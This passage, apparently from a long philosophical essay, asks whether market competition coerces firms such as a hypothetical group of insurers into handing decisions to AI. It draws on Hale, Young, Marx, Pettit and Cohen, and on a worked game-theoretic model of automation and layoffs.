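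Zwolinski's own proposal has two stages. He first identifies coercion without using moral terms. Property restricts people's options and state-backed power enforces the restriction, so markets are coercive. He then asks how much this coercion matters in a given case, which is a question of degree. It matters a lot in a company town, in a labour market with only one employer, or when a firm imposes arbitration in bad faith. It often matters little in a competitive market with a decent safety net, because people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and power is dispersed. Zwolinski regards this as a better defence of markets than the libertarian one. A commenter on his summary pointed out that the first stage leaves out robbers, who coerce people without any institution behind them. This is a reason to treat power backed by institutions as one source of coercion among several.

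These considerations point in different directions for the insurers. Power is dispersed, since no single customer or rival could ruin the fifth firm. But the firm has few alternatives, and fewer each year as trained underwriters become harder to find. How far anyone's vital interests are at stake depends on things outside the insurance market, such as what happens to a claims handler who loses her job or a small haulier whose claim the system wrongly rejects. If the safety net were good, Zwolinski would probably not rank the case among the worrying ones. But the dispersed power that he counts in a market's favour also leaves the fifth firm with nobody to bargain with. It cannot negotiate with several thousand customers who leave one at a time, whereas it could negotiate with one large customer who wanted cheaper cover, and the two might agree to keep people in charge of disputed claims.

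In *Coercion in Employment*, a reply to a post by Zwolinski, Anderson limits the concept at the first stage instead. Anderson agrees with Hale that the state coerces people when it enforces property rights, and that this gives many employers power over their workers, but argues that an employer coerces only when it uses this power at will, for purposes of its own choosing. Competition forces every employer to demand that staff turn up and do their jobs, so those demands are not coercive. A demand for sex is coercive because it serves no productive purpose of the firm. Anderson finds it harder to judge a firm that restricts its workers' toilet visits, and suggests looking at what similar firms do and whether this one is robustly profitable.

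The same test would help with firms that blame their rivals for their own decision to automate. If an insurer replaces its underwriters when it is earning well and comparable firms have kept theirs, its directors chose to do so. Similarly, a bank that insists a borrower automate because the loan would otherwise be unsafe is passing on pressure from the market, but if it insists because it owns shares in the supplier, it is using its power for its own ends. The drawback of drawing the line here is that the more severe the competition is, the fewer coercers Anderson will find.

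### Legal rules that could be different

Hale adds that the pressure on the fifth insurer depends on rules that people made. His favourite illustration, which Hafiz describes, was a 1928 Supreme Court case about a tree disease in Virginia. The disease did not harm cedars but destroyed the fruit of apple trees, and a state law allowed officials to cut down infected cedars to protect the orchards. The court upheld the law, reasoning that doing nothing and letting the apple growers suffer would also have been a choice. A legislature that allows insurers to hand claims to AI systems, and leaves customers free to reward them for it, has likewise chosen whom to protect. Hale noted in 1923 that the law protects owners from some losses but not from others, such as those caused by competition, and that it gave no such protection to a skill acquired at great cost or to an ordinary job. An underwriter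 with twenty years of training is exposed to such losses because no legislature has decided otherwise.

This part of the argument applies better to firms than to states. One limit Hafiz lists is that Hale's approach does not address the global economy. Military rivalry is even further from Hale's examples, because no court or police force has authority over two governments that fear each other's weapons.

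A weakness of this view is that finding coercion settles very little. A law that kept people in charge of claims would itself coerce the firms that wanted to automate and the hauliers who preferred the lower premium. Hale accepted this, and thought that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who did the constraining but not the amount of legal constraint. In a later book he proposed comparing the liberties on each side and protecting the more vital one, but Hafiz points out that Hale never specified what makes a liberty vital. Hafiz also worries that a rule of maximising overall liberty could justify forcing some people to work if others gained enough from it.

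Courts run into the same difficulty with contracts. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to find that a steel company had put the United States government under duress when it negotiated a 22% profit on ships during the First World War. Justice Hugo Black warned that otherwise every concession to a reasonable demand would count as compulsion. Hale replied that every such concession is compelled, and that courts should examine whether the terms are reasonable. By that standard, the fifth insurer would have to show that the supplier's terms were exorbitant to escape its contract. Showing that it had been under pressure would not be enough. And if pressure from customers and lenders is coercion, the first insurer to automate probably faced some too, so its chairman could make the same plea as the last insurer's chairman.

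## The view that social structures compel without a compeller

Hale traced the pressure on a firm to its customers and lenders. Others don't look for people who apply the pressure. They explain a person's very poor options by laws, habits, buildings and the ordinary conduct of thousands of strangers, who may have done nothing wrong. If such an explanation can support a claim of coercion, the fifth insurer could have been coerced even though nobody threatened it.

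### Sandy's search for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her run-down building in the city to convert it into condominiums. She already commutes more than three hours a day and hopes to live closer to the mall. The few flats there cost too much, and most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the far side of the city. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes from work by car, and uses her savings for the down payment on a car. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She doesn't have the money and may become homeless.

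Nobody in the story wrongs Sandy, and an agent at a flat-finding service even goes out of his way to arrange viewings for her. Young still calls her situation an injustice rather than mere bad luck. A shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing to the market, and it results from the normal workings of building, lending and land-use planning. Young calls the injustice structural because no particular person or small group brought it about.

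A structure in Young's sense includes legal and customary rules, such as landlords' practice of asking for a large deposit. It also includes the physical results of earlier decisions, such as the routes of motorways and railway lines. People occupy positions in relation to one another, as tenants, developers or members of a zoning board, and each position opens some options and closes others. The last part is the combined effects of everyone's actions, which nobody may have wanted. Young insists that none of this exists apart from what people do. For example, families move to the suburbs because they think life there is more comfortable. Better schools and shops follow them, some city neighbourhoods lose people and money, and the belief comes true. Sandy shares this belief, and by acting on it she adds a little to the demand that prices her out.

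The insurers' market has the same features. The rules let customers leave when their policies run out and let a machine settle claims. After ten years the trained underwriters have gone, and their absence hampers a firm much as the lack of a railway line hampers Sandy. Each firm has to cover its costs from premiums that the others can undercut. The combined effect is a fully automated industry, which all five boards would have preferred to avoid. Young borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finalities" for results that nobody intends and that may run against the participants' own aims.

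*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as existing when institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while letting others dominate or giving them abundant resources. Constraint alone is not unjust on this definition, because every social structure both constrains and enables people. Owners of apartment buildings also face structural constraints, as Young says in the earlier lecture, but their position is very different from Sandy's.

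Young's definition of structural injustice includes domination and deprivation but not coercion, although her article reports other people's views that mention it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that institutions make some people more vulnerable to coercion, domination or deprivation, and campaigners against sweatshops say that garment workers suffer all three. In the lecture, Young says that some people "will be forced to scrimp on food and dental care" to pay the rent, but a choice can be forced without a coercer, as Olsaretti's theory allows. Anyone who cites Young to show that competition coerces is therefore extending her view.

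Young's nearest parallel to the insurers is the owner of a small clothing factory. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, often through a chain of importers, exporters and contractors. The owners at the bottom of such chains say they cannot raise wages or pay for ventilation, because they are close to insolvency and competitors constantly try to undercut them. Young finds this plausible in many cases. But in her account the victims of the injustice are the workers, some only 13 or 14 years old, who typically work ten to sixteen hours a day in peak seasons. She also thinks an owner who breaks labour law should be punished despite the competition. By analogy, the fifth insurer's chairman could be telling the truth about the pressure on his firm without being a victim in Young's sense.

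### Competition as an external force

The idea that competition compels the capitalist as well as the worker goes back at least to Karl Marx. In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx says he treats individual capitalists and landowners only as "personifications of economic categories". He adds that he would be the last to hold individuals responsible for the conditions that made them what they are.

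In the chapter on the working day, Marx argues that free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as an external coercive law. The German word is *Zwangsgesetz*, and *Zwang* can mean compulsion as well as coercion, so we can't tell from the English translation alone which he meant. As an illustration, he cites an 1863 petition in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to restrict child labour. They said that they deplored the practice but could not end it by an agreement among themselves, a position much like that of the directors of the five insurers.

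Recent writers have developed Marx's remarks into theories of impersonal domination. William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads *Capital* as a contribution to the republican tradition, which understands freedom as the absence of domination. People who live by selling things have to keep adjusting to prices, which result from many purchases that the buyers don't have to justify to them. Roberts argues that this makes both capitalists and workers dependent on other people's arbitrary decisions, even though they have no master.

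Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for the silent pressure that economic relations put on workers. Mau distinguishes economic power, which works through the material conditions people need to live, from violence and ideology, which act on people directly. This describes the later years of the insurers' story well. Once the underwriters have left and reinsurers, brokers and repair shops have built their software around automated claims, a firm can hardly operate any other way, and nobody has to threaten or persuade it.

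In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis describes structural domination as a relation between those who dominate, those they dominate, and the roles and norms that uphold the arrangement. Under capitalism, he argues, it presupposes collective power but "no joint agency", so the dominators need not act together. Suppose a claims handler loses her job and none of the five insurers will hire another person to do such work. She faces the power of the whole industry, although the firms never met to discuss her. The fifth insurer is harder to describe as dominated in this way, because it belongs to the group whose power she faces.

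### The republican objection

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. He wants people to be independent of one another's will, which he distinguishes from being independent of all contingencies, or self-sufficient. An insurer whose income depends on what hauliers will pay lacks only self-sufficiency, which nobody has. Pettit adds that a dominator must know about his power, because someone who is unaware that he has the means to interfere with another person cannot, strictly speaking, do so. Prices have neither a will nor knowledge, so on this view they cannot dominate anyone.

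Pettit accepts that structures matter. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, quotes an earlier book in which Pettit says that when some people can dominate others, it is usually because of how their society is organised, and that they may do so without wishing to. On this view, the structure gives an employer power, but the employer, who has a will, does the dominating. Yet Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model case of non-domination, because nobody can set the price at will and a worker can easily leave a bad employer.

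Pettit and Roberts both start from the fact that no one controls market prices, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about what is bad about having a master. If the harm is being subject to the master's will, competition cures it by removing the master. If the harm is having to adapt constantly to decisions that nobody has to justify, competition may spread it to everyone.

Pettit seems to have the stronger argument about firms. His test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power to interfere. The fifth insurer's chairman can do this with his rivals, who have no such power over him, though his own claims handlers may find it harder to do with him. Pettit also considers threats to the basic liberties the most serious, such as threats to managing one's own affairs, moving house or making contracts,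 and employing underwriters at a profit is hardly a basic liberty. But this shows only that "domination" is the wrong word for the firm's position, and the firm may still be unable to keep its underwriters and stay in business.

### Steering without commands

The philosopher Waheed Hussain asked how a market gets people to do things. In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), he imagines a gym teacher who wants his students to run a certain distance. The teacher organises a football match and promises the winners better grades. A student who stands still gives the other team a chance to attack, so she soon has to move again, and everyone runs about as far as the teacher wanted without being ordered to.

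Hussain thinks markets work similarly, even on the people who run companies. If an oil company's chief executive refuses on moral grounds to expand drilling, the owners may replace him, or a competitor may take the business. Hussain calls such executives "handmaidens of the market". Markets draw people into patterns of activity regardless of what they think of those patterns, which he compares to a government that makes laws without regard for public opinion. He calls this potentially authoritarian but does not want to abolish markets, because he accepts that nothing else coordinates production as efficiently.

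Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, is sympathetic but argues that Hussain treats several different complaints as one. Commands bypass a person's judgment in a way that markets do not. A student who obeys an order to run sets aside her own opinion about whether running is worthwhile, whereas an opponent's sprint only changes what she must do to win. Franklin-Hall also doubts Hussain's comparison of people in markets to mice that a scientist steers through a maze by opening and closing doors. The scientist's purpose is foreign to the mice, but an efficient market helps people get what they want, since efficiency is defined by their own preferences.

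Franklin-Hall is left with two related defects in prices and a separate problem with competition. Prices are opaque, because they do not show people what they are contributing to, and they are insensitive to many moral reasons. Competition exerts what he calls "quasi-coercive pressure". In the insurers' case, these problems mainly affect different people. The directors know exactly what is happening to them, so their problem is pressure. The hauliers are under much less pressure, but they cannot tell from a premium whether a person or a machine will decide their claims. A compulsory label would help a haulier who is willing to pay extra for a person to decide. It would not help the directors if most hauliers read the label and still bought the cheaper policy. A law that allowed directors to forgo some profit would not help them either, because they would still face competition. Franklin-Hall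 makes the same point about a similar proposal.

Not all such pressure gives grounds for complaint. Franklin-Hall suggests comparing the complaints that different people could make about different arrangements. Someone who must work harder than she wants in order to keep her customers probably has no serious complaint, but someone whom competition deprives of any real chance of a secure job might have one. The fifth insurer would have to explain why thousands of hauliers should pay more so that its directors could run the firm as they prefer. That explanation is hard to give if the directors simply like working with people, and easier if the system often rejects valid claims.

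The reply about the maze may weaken as AI spreads. If wages shrink, as Kulveit and colleagues think they could, most households will have less to spend, and production will respond less to what they want. Most people would then have about as little influence over production as the mice have over the doors, though the outcome could still be efficient in the economist's sense.

### Firms, great powers and the people who lose influence

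The philosopher Jonathan Wolff's test for structural injustice can help assess whether these ideas support the claim that competition coerces firms into handing control to AI. As *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024) summarises it, the test requires a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason to regard the harm as an injustice. Without such a reason, Wolff would call it only structural harm, which is unfortunate but not unjust.

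The insurers' market clearly has a structure, and the loss of customers is a mechanism that keeps it in place, but it is hard to see the injustice to the fifth firm. Sandy needs somewhere to live with her children, whereas the insurer had no right to its customers. It also has none of the capacities that Young wants everyone to be able to develop. Pettit's suggestion that dominating a collective body matters because of what it does to the members also applies here. If the firm closes, its shareholders lose part of their savings and its directors look for other posts, usually with much better prospects than Sandy's. A firm under severe pressure may therefore have a forced choice without suffering a structural injustice.

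Powerful states have an even weaker claim to be coerced. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on Young's last book, points out that she cannot describe the governments of affluent countries as coerced into tolerating sweatshops, since she maintains that they could and should do much more about the problem. Similarly, a government that helps set the pace of AI development and could propose limits on it can hardly claim to be helpless. Young is more lenient towards poor states that exempt factories from taxes and regulation. They compete with other poor states for investment they desperately need, and international lenders press them to cut public spending. A small country could make a similar plea if it let a foreign company's AI system run its tax office because investors expected this and its neighbours had already agreed.

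Workers and citizens fit Young's definition much better. The republican theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that capitalism structurally dominates workers because they own no productive property and so have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour. Defenders of markets reply that strong competition between employers, together with grants of capital or a basic income, would give workers such alternatives. Bryan thinks this would not be enough, because people with acceptable alternatives can still need someone else's cooperation or permission to do any productive work.

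AI makes this dispute more pressing. Competition between employers protects a claims handler only as long as some of them want to hire her. If all five insurers automate, moving from one to another won't help her. A basic income would pay her rent, but she would then depend on a state that may also need her less, if Kulveit and colleagues are right. She could have enough to live on and still be under a systematic threat of domination.

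But the directors hand over control, not the claims handler, who loses her job and her influence as a result. Her case is therefore not one of coerced handover. The people who transfer control under pressure are mostly not the people with the strongest claim of injustice. An argument that moves from one group to the other proves nothing about either, so a firm cannot use the injustice its employees suffered to excuse what it did to them.

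Some people belong to both groups. One example would be a self-employed loss adjuster who inspects damaged lorries and tells insurers what the repairs should cost. Her competitors let an AI system make these judgments and finish five reports in the time she needs for one. Fees fall until she can no longer pay for her flat by working in the old way, so she hands her judgments over to the system too. If competition can coerce without a coercer, it coerces her, because her alternatives threaten a basic need, her predicament comes from many people acting within accepted rules, and she is the one who hands over control.

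### What "structural coercion" explains

The term for cases like hers, "structural coercion", comes from medical ethics. Fisher (2013) introduced it in *Expanding the frame of voluntariness in informed consent* to describe how social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in clinical research. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* traces the idea to the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer, who used "structural violence" for social arrangements that injure people. Fisher argues that the usual concepts, coercion and undue influence, focus on what a researcher does to a participant. But a researcher may behave impeccably towards a patient who enrols because she has no other way to get treatment.

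Kingori (2015), in *The ‘empty choice’*, studied such conditions at two African research locations between 2007 and 2014, using observation, 42 interviews and 11 group discussions with frontline research staff. Public clinics lacked resources, while the research institutions offered drugs, trained doctors and comfortable rooms. The staff thought that many participants had no real alternative to joining a study. This is evidence of how staff saw the participants' choices, which the participants might have described differently. Kingori stresses that structural coercion does not imply that people misunderstand what they are agreeing to.

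"Constraint" would cover all this, but it would also cover Sandy, whose bad options don't push her towards any particular act that others want from her. Structural coercion does push people towards such an act. The patients' circumstances push them towards enrolment, and research institutions need people to enrol. The concept also leads us to expect that some groups will give in more readily than others, and Fisher wants ethicists to look at which social groups take part in research. Applied to AI, it suggests that firms with thin margins and small reserves should automate sooner than similar firms that have the money to wait. Researchers could check this prediction, which the idea of constraint doesn't give us because every firm is constrained in some way.

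The term can mislead, because "coercion" suggests that the agreement is invalid. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, reserve "consent-undermining coercion" for the kind that makes certain actions impermissible and certain agreements unenforceable. Treating structural coercion this way would be perverse. If poverty invalidated a patient's consent, the study would have to turn her away, and she would lose her treatment and remain poor. Cancelling the loss adjuster's contract with her software supplier would likewise leave her with the same competitors and no software. She needs better alternatives, such as a higher fee for reports written by a person.

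*Are Markets Coercive?* objects that Hale counts too much as coercion. The same objection applies to structural coercion unless there is some threshold for how bad the alternatives must be. The idea of a forced choice already includes such a threshold, and it doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. "Structural coercion" adds that the lack of alternatives has social causes, affects some groups more than others, and pushes everyone affected in the same direction. The term is useful for describing the loss adjuster's situation, but it exaggerates the situation of an insurer that would merely earn less.

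Kingori also describes the related idea of soft coercion, which includes pressure to stay in a study after joining it. People with HIV need drugs for life, so a participant who gets them through a study can hardly withdraw, whatever she thought when she enrolled. Similarly, the directors who signed the contract for the claims system may have had a real choice that their successors do not have.

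## What one firm can refuse and what all firms can refuse

The fifth insurer's chairman says that his own firm had no choice, whereas the directors are talking about all five firms when they say they would have preferred people to stay in charge everywhere. What each member of a group can do may differ from what all the members can do together. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen used this difference in an argument about workers in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He saw some truth in both the Marxist claim that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour and the opposing claim that any worker can save, borrow and open a small business.

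### Ten people and one key

Cohen imagines ten people locked in a room with one key. Any of them can use it, but the door will let only one person out. Suppose that none of them wants to leave, and that nobody would stop anyone who tried. Each is then free to leave as long as the others don't, although at least nine will stay whatever happens. Cohen calls this collective unfreedom. He defines a group as collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it.

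Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. Only a few could have become shopkeepers or small employers, so they were collectively unfree to leave the working class. But there were more ways out than workers trying to use them, so he concluded that each worker was individually free to leave. He thought some ways out went unused because leaving takes great effort, because people who grew up as workers may find it hard to be anything else, and because some workers do not want to impose on others the hardships they have known themselves.

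Cohen's conclusion that each individual is free depends on few people trying to leave. George Brenkert challenged this step, and Cohen (1985) restated and defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* The conclusion would not apply to the five insurers, because all five boards want people to stay in charge. If the market had room for only one firm with human underwriters, more boards would want that position than could have it, and Cohen's reason for calling each of them free would no longer hold.

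Cohen also considers an objection from the left, that many workers lack the skills to run a business. He replies that being free to do something is different from being able to do it. He was free to swim the English Channel, for example, though he could not have managed it. He makes an exception for people who are unable to do something because of what others have done. If the jailer starves the ten until none of them can lift the key, none of them is free to leave. An insurer that finds no underwriters to hire in the tenth year is in a similar position, because other firms' decisions have left it unable to refuse to automate. It may have no complaint against those firms, since they did not mean to weaken it, but by Cohen's standard it is still unfree.

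### A cave without a jailer

An opponent can ask whether the argument still holds without the jailer. Suppose a rockfall traps ten miners in a cave, and the only way out is a hole that will let just one of them escape. No person is keeping the miners in, so perhaps they are merely unable to leave. The same would then be true of workers if there are few openings for small businesses and nobody decided to limit them.

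Cohen answers that the miners are obviously forced to stay, so people can be forced without anyone forcing them. He adds that if someone must be doing the forcing, it can be the miner who gets out, because he closes the way out for the rest. An economy, unlike a cave, also depends on what people do, especially when the state enforces property rights. So other people force workers to remain workers, even if nobody forces the miners to remain in the cave. And even if workers are merely unable to stop being workers, rather than forced to remain so, that should still trouble us.

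His first answer fits the idea of a forced choice, which Aristotle's sailors also faced in the storm, but it does not show that anyone coerced the miners. The point about property rights introduces human agents, as Hale did, and has the same drawback, that nearly everyone turns out to be one of them. The remark about the escaping miner is stranger, because it implies that the agent is the one person who got out. Among firms, the equivalent would be an insurer that managed to keep its underwriters. In some markets the pressure does come from such firms, perverse as that sounds.

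### Objections to collective unfreedom

Collective unfreedom is very common. Any well-qualified school-leaver is free to apply to Harvard and may get in, but Harvard cannot admit them all, and few people would call this oppression. Cohen replies that whether collective unfreedom is oppressive depends on what the members of the group cannot all do. Applicants whom Harvard rejects can go to Princeton or Yale, whereas workers who cannot leave their class have to keep working under somebody else's orders. Opponents also point out that capitalists could not all become workers. Cohen answers that the working class has room for far more capitalists than the capitalist class has for workers, and that most workers would gladly swap places while most capitalists would not. He adds that a capitalist can always give his money away.

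The political philosopher John Gray thinks capitalist institutions promote freedom best, and that Cohen's argument fails at several crucial points. His *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* separates three of Cohen's claims about workers: private property makes them unfree, they are collectively unfree, and they are forced to sell their labour. The difference between being collectively unfree and being forced also matters for the insurers. Even if an industry could not keep people in charge at every firm, it would not follow that any particular firm was forced to automate. To judge that, one would have to know how many firms wanted to refuse and what happened to those that tried.

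Other critics attack Cohen's claim that each worker is free. Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, argues that Cohen has not established it. In one of Ehring's examples, a prisoner who works hard and saves can leave prison for six months. He never has to return if he does well outside and also wins a lottery, but the chance of this is only 5%. Staying in prison is worth 10 to him, permanent release 50, and going back after failing 5, so taking the chance is worth 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25 on average. That is not a terrible alternative to 10, but Ehring still thinks that in an important sense the prisoner is forced to remain a prisoner, because he can count only on a temporary absence. A worker whose new shop closes within the year is in much the same position, as is an insurer that can pay its underwriters out of its reserves for a year or two.

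Ehring concludes that freedom and coercion are matters of degree, so there is no definite answer to whether workers are forced to sell their labour. He also discusses an alternative with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 20% chance of one worth 1, where anything below 4 is a disaster. Its average value is 4.2, but it may still be too risky to attempt. A board that bets the whole firm on human underwriters could face similar odds. Even if refusal would have had a tolerable outcome on average, the board may not have had an acceptable alternative.

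Cohen's room is also a puzzle for people who think that a society's freedom is just the sum of its members' freedom. If nobody wants to leave, each of the ten is free to go, so the room seems to contain as much freedom as one with an open door. Republicans can explain what is missing as domination. Each prisoner can leave only until one of the other nine does, so each is at the mercy of the others, even though all ten are equally powerful. This explanation doesn't depend on the group having a freedom beyond that of its members.

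On Pettit's own view of domination, it is doubtful that the prisoners dominate one another and more doubtful that firms do. Pettit holds that other people do not dominate me if my freedom merely depends on what several of them happen to want about unrelated matters. A prisoner who leaves presumably wants to get out, not to lock the others in, and a firm that takes the last place in a market wants the customers.

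### A niche with room for two

Some markets do work like Cohen's room. Suppose ten companies are about to start advising hauliers by telephone on contracts and customs forms. Some hauliers will pay for a human adviser, but only enough of them to support two companies. The rest would rather go without advice than pay that much, but they would buy an automated service at a tenth of the price. Any of the ten companies can employ human advisers and do well, as long as no more than one other does the same. If three try it, each gets two thirds of the business it needs, and if all ten try it, each gets a fifth.

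In this niche, the companies that automate don't harm those that refuse, and even help them by leaving them the customers who want a human adviser. If a company wanted to keep human advisers but two others got there first, it would be false for it to say that it had to automate because its competitors did. It might be true that it had to automate because those two kept their human advisers, which would put them in the position of Cohen's escaping miner.

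Demand for human advisers is too small to support all ten companies, so eight have to automate or close, whatever they agree among themselves. But the fact that few customers will pay extra for a person does not by itself show that a firm is in a niche. Hauliers cannot do without insurance as easily as they can do without advice. If every insurer available to them kept its underwriters, they would have nowhere cheaper to go, and all the insurers could survive as before. The small number of hauliers willing to pay extra limits how many insurers can keep their underwriters only once some firm offers automated policies.

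### A temptation that every firm has

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which firms could all hold back on replacing workers with AI, and would earn more if they did. In this market, workers are also customers, so a worker who is replaced spends less at every firm in the industry. The firm that replaced the worker keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales.

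The firms in the model are identical, produce the same amount and sell at one price, so each gets an equal share of the industry's sales. They all choose at the same time what fraction of their tasks to automate. Except for the number of firms, the values below are Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 5 |
| w | Wage for one task-position (the work of one employee) | 1 |
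| c | Cost of having AI do that work | 0.3 |
| s | Saving from automating it, w − c | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that laid-off workers make up from new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Sales the whole industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| k | How quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| a | Share of its own tasks that a firm automates | to be found |
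| R | Sum of the shares that the other four firms automate | varies |

A laid-off worker loses a wage of 1 and makes up 0.3 of it, for a net loss of 0.7. The worker would have spent half of that in the industry, so the industry's sales fall by ℓ = 0.35.

Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per task-position changes by

s·a − (k/2)·a² − (ℓ/N)·(a + R)

The first term is what the firm saves on wages. The second is the cost of fitting AI into its work, which rises faster and faster because the firm automates the easiest tasks first. The third is the firm's share of the industry's lost sales.

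If the firm automates slightly more, it saves s, but pays k·a to make the change and loses ℓ/N in sales. It does best to continue until these are equal, when

a = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63

Now suppose the five firms choose one rate together. They have to count the whole loss of 0.35 for every automated task, since among them they bear all of it. The best common rate is

a = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35

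So each firm automates 63% of its tasks, although all of them would profit more at 35%. Compared with no automation, each firm gains 0.022 per task-position at 63% but would gain 0.061 at 35%. Workers are also worse off at the higher rate, because average income per position falls to about 56% of the old wage instead of about 75%.

Each firm still has a reason to break an agreement on the lower rate:

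| Change in one firm's profit | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.017 |
| It automates 63% | +0.100 | +0.022 |

Raising its automation rate from 35% to 63% increases the firm's profit by 0.039, whether or not the other four hold back. The rivals' choices affect the profit formula only through R, which is not multiplied by anything the firm controls. Automating 63% is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the most profitable choice whatever the others do. If the four rivals also move from 35% to 63%, the firm loses 0.078, but 63% is still its most profitable rate.

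Automation rises with the number of rivals, though. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and automates 35%. With two firms the rate is about 53%, and with very many it approaches 70%. Each extra competitor lets a firm pass more of the damage to others, which is more like permission to pollute than pressure.

If tasks do not become harder to automate (k is zero), firms automate either everything or nothing, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the result can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AI costs 0.75 of the wage, so that automating saves 0.25. A firm's own decision to automate loses it 0.07 in sales, which is less than the saving, so every firm automates every task. Each firm then loses 0.35 in sales to save 0.25, leaving it 0.10 worse off per task-position than if none had automated.

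In August 2026 the political writer John Ganz read the model as Marx's theory of competition in the language of conventional economics. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) writes that competition coerces firms into doing things that keep each of them afloat but undermine the economy they all depend on. He is right that the outcome is bad for the firms. But a firm in the model would automate 63% of its tasks even if all its rivals promised to automate none and kept their word. It automates to earn more, and the model has no rule that puts it out of business if it earns less.

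An example near the beginning of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper fits this reading. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. In their account, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said he made the cuts because AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, and he mentioned other companies only to predict that most would reach the same conclusion within a year.

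The model also leaves out much of what happens to the five insurers. In its basic version, firms do not win customers from each other by automating, but the first insurer did. Claims handlers also don't buy lorry insurance, and if workers spend nothing on what their industry sells, ℓ is zero and the firms' profits are highest when they all automate 70% of their tasks. The demand trap therefore applies better to supermarkets, or to the economy as a whole, than to a trade whose customers are other businesses. The insurers could still be in a similar trap if automation caused some other loss that they all shared, such as hauliers coming to distrust insurance in general. The model also counts layoffs but not decisions that people can no longer take back. If laid-off workers found equally good jobs elsewhere, the trap would disappear, but AI would still be deciding the claims.

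In their March 2026 abstract, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stated that only a tax on automation could correct the excess. In the later abstract that Ganz quotes, they still list several remedies that would fail, but no longer say that the tax is the only one that would work. A model like this can show that the trap is possible and what it would depend on. For instance, if laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

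### Refusing as long as the others refuse

A firm's best choice can also depend on what its rivals do. Suppose an insurer that automates earns 6, whatever its rivals do. One that keeps its underwriters earns 10, minus 1.5 for each rival that automates. An insurer needs to earn at least 5 to stay in business.

| Rivals that automate | Earnings if the firm refuses | Earnings if it automates |
|---|---|---|
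| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but the loss of trained underwriters and the switch to automated claims by brokers and repair shops could produce something like them. Each firm that automates would make refusal more expensive for the rest. The last firm with human underwriters would be paying to train people whom no other firm trains and to send documents that no one else uses. Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that a party gains more from an action, relative to the alternative, when more others take it.

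If all five firms refuse, a firm that automates alone earns 6 instead of 10, so none has a reason to do it. Once all five have automated, a firm that goes back alone earns 4 and closes. Both situations are stable, but every firm prefers the one in which all refuse. Each firm lacks assurance that the others will refuse too, which game theorists call an assurance problem.

If one or two of the five firms automate, the others still do better by refusing. With two automated, refusing earns each of the other three 7. If a third automates, the remaining two would earn more by following. But until one of them does, each of the three automated firms would do better by going back, earning 7, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they still can. If they have dismissed their underwriters and discarded their procedures, and the decision has become a handover, only the two remaining firms can still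 change course, and they will automate.

Expecting rivals to automate can be enough to make every firm automate, even if none has done so yet. If a board thinks each of its four rivals will automate with a probability of more than two thirds, refusing pays less than 6 on average and the board should automate too. Below that probability, refusing pays better on average but may still look too dangerous. At one half, for example, it pays 7 on average, but there is a one in sixteen chance that all four rivals automate and the firm closes. This is the referee's problem in Ehring's paper again, and a cautious board might well prefer the safe 6 from automating.

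In the same essay, Ganz describes this situation well, drawing on the economist James Crotty, who thought firms often make enormous investments because they fear what will happen if their competitors invest first. A company may consider a new technology overpriced, and may even expect it to lower profits throughout the industry, but think it riskier still to sit out while its rivals spend billions. Crotty called this competitively coerced investment. Unlike the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, such a company would hold back if it could rely on its rivals to do so.

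### Which firms can blame their rivals

When a firm says it had to automate because its rivals did, we can ask what it would have done if they had kept their people. A company in the niche would have had less room to keep its own people. A firm facing the temptation would have automated just as much. Only a firm with an assurance problem would have refused to automate, so only such a firm can truthfully give its rivals' automation as its reason.

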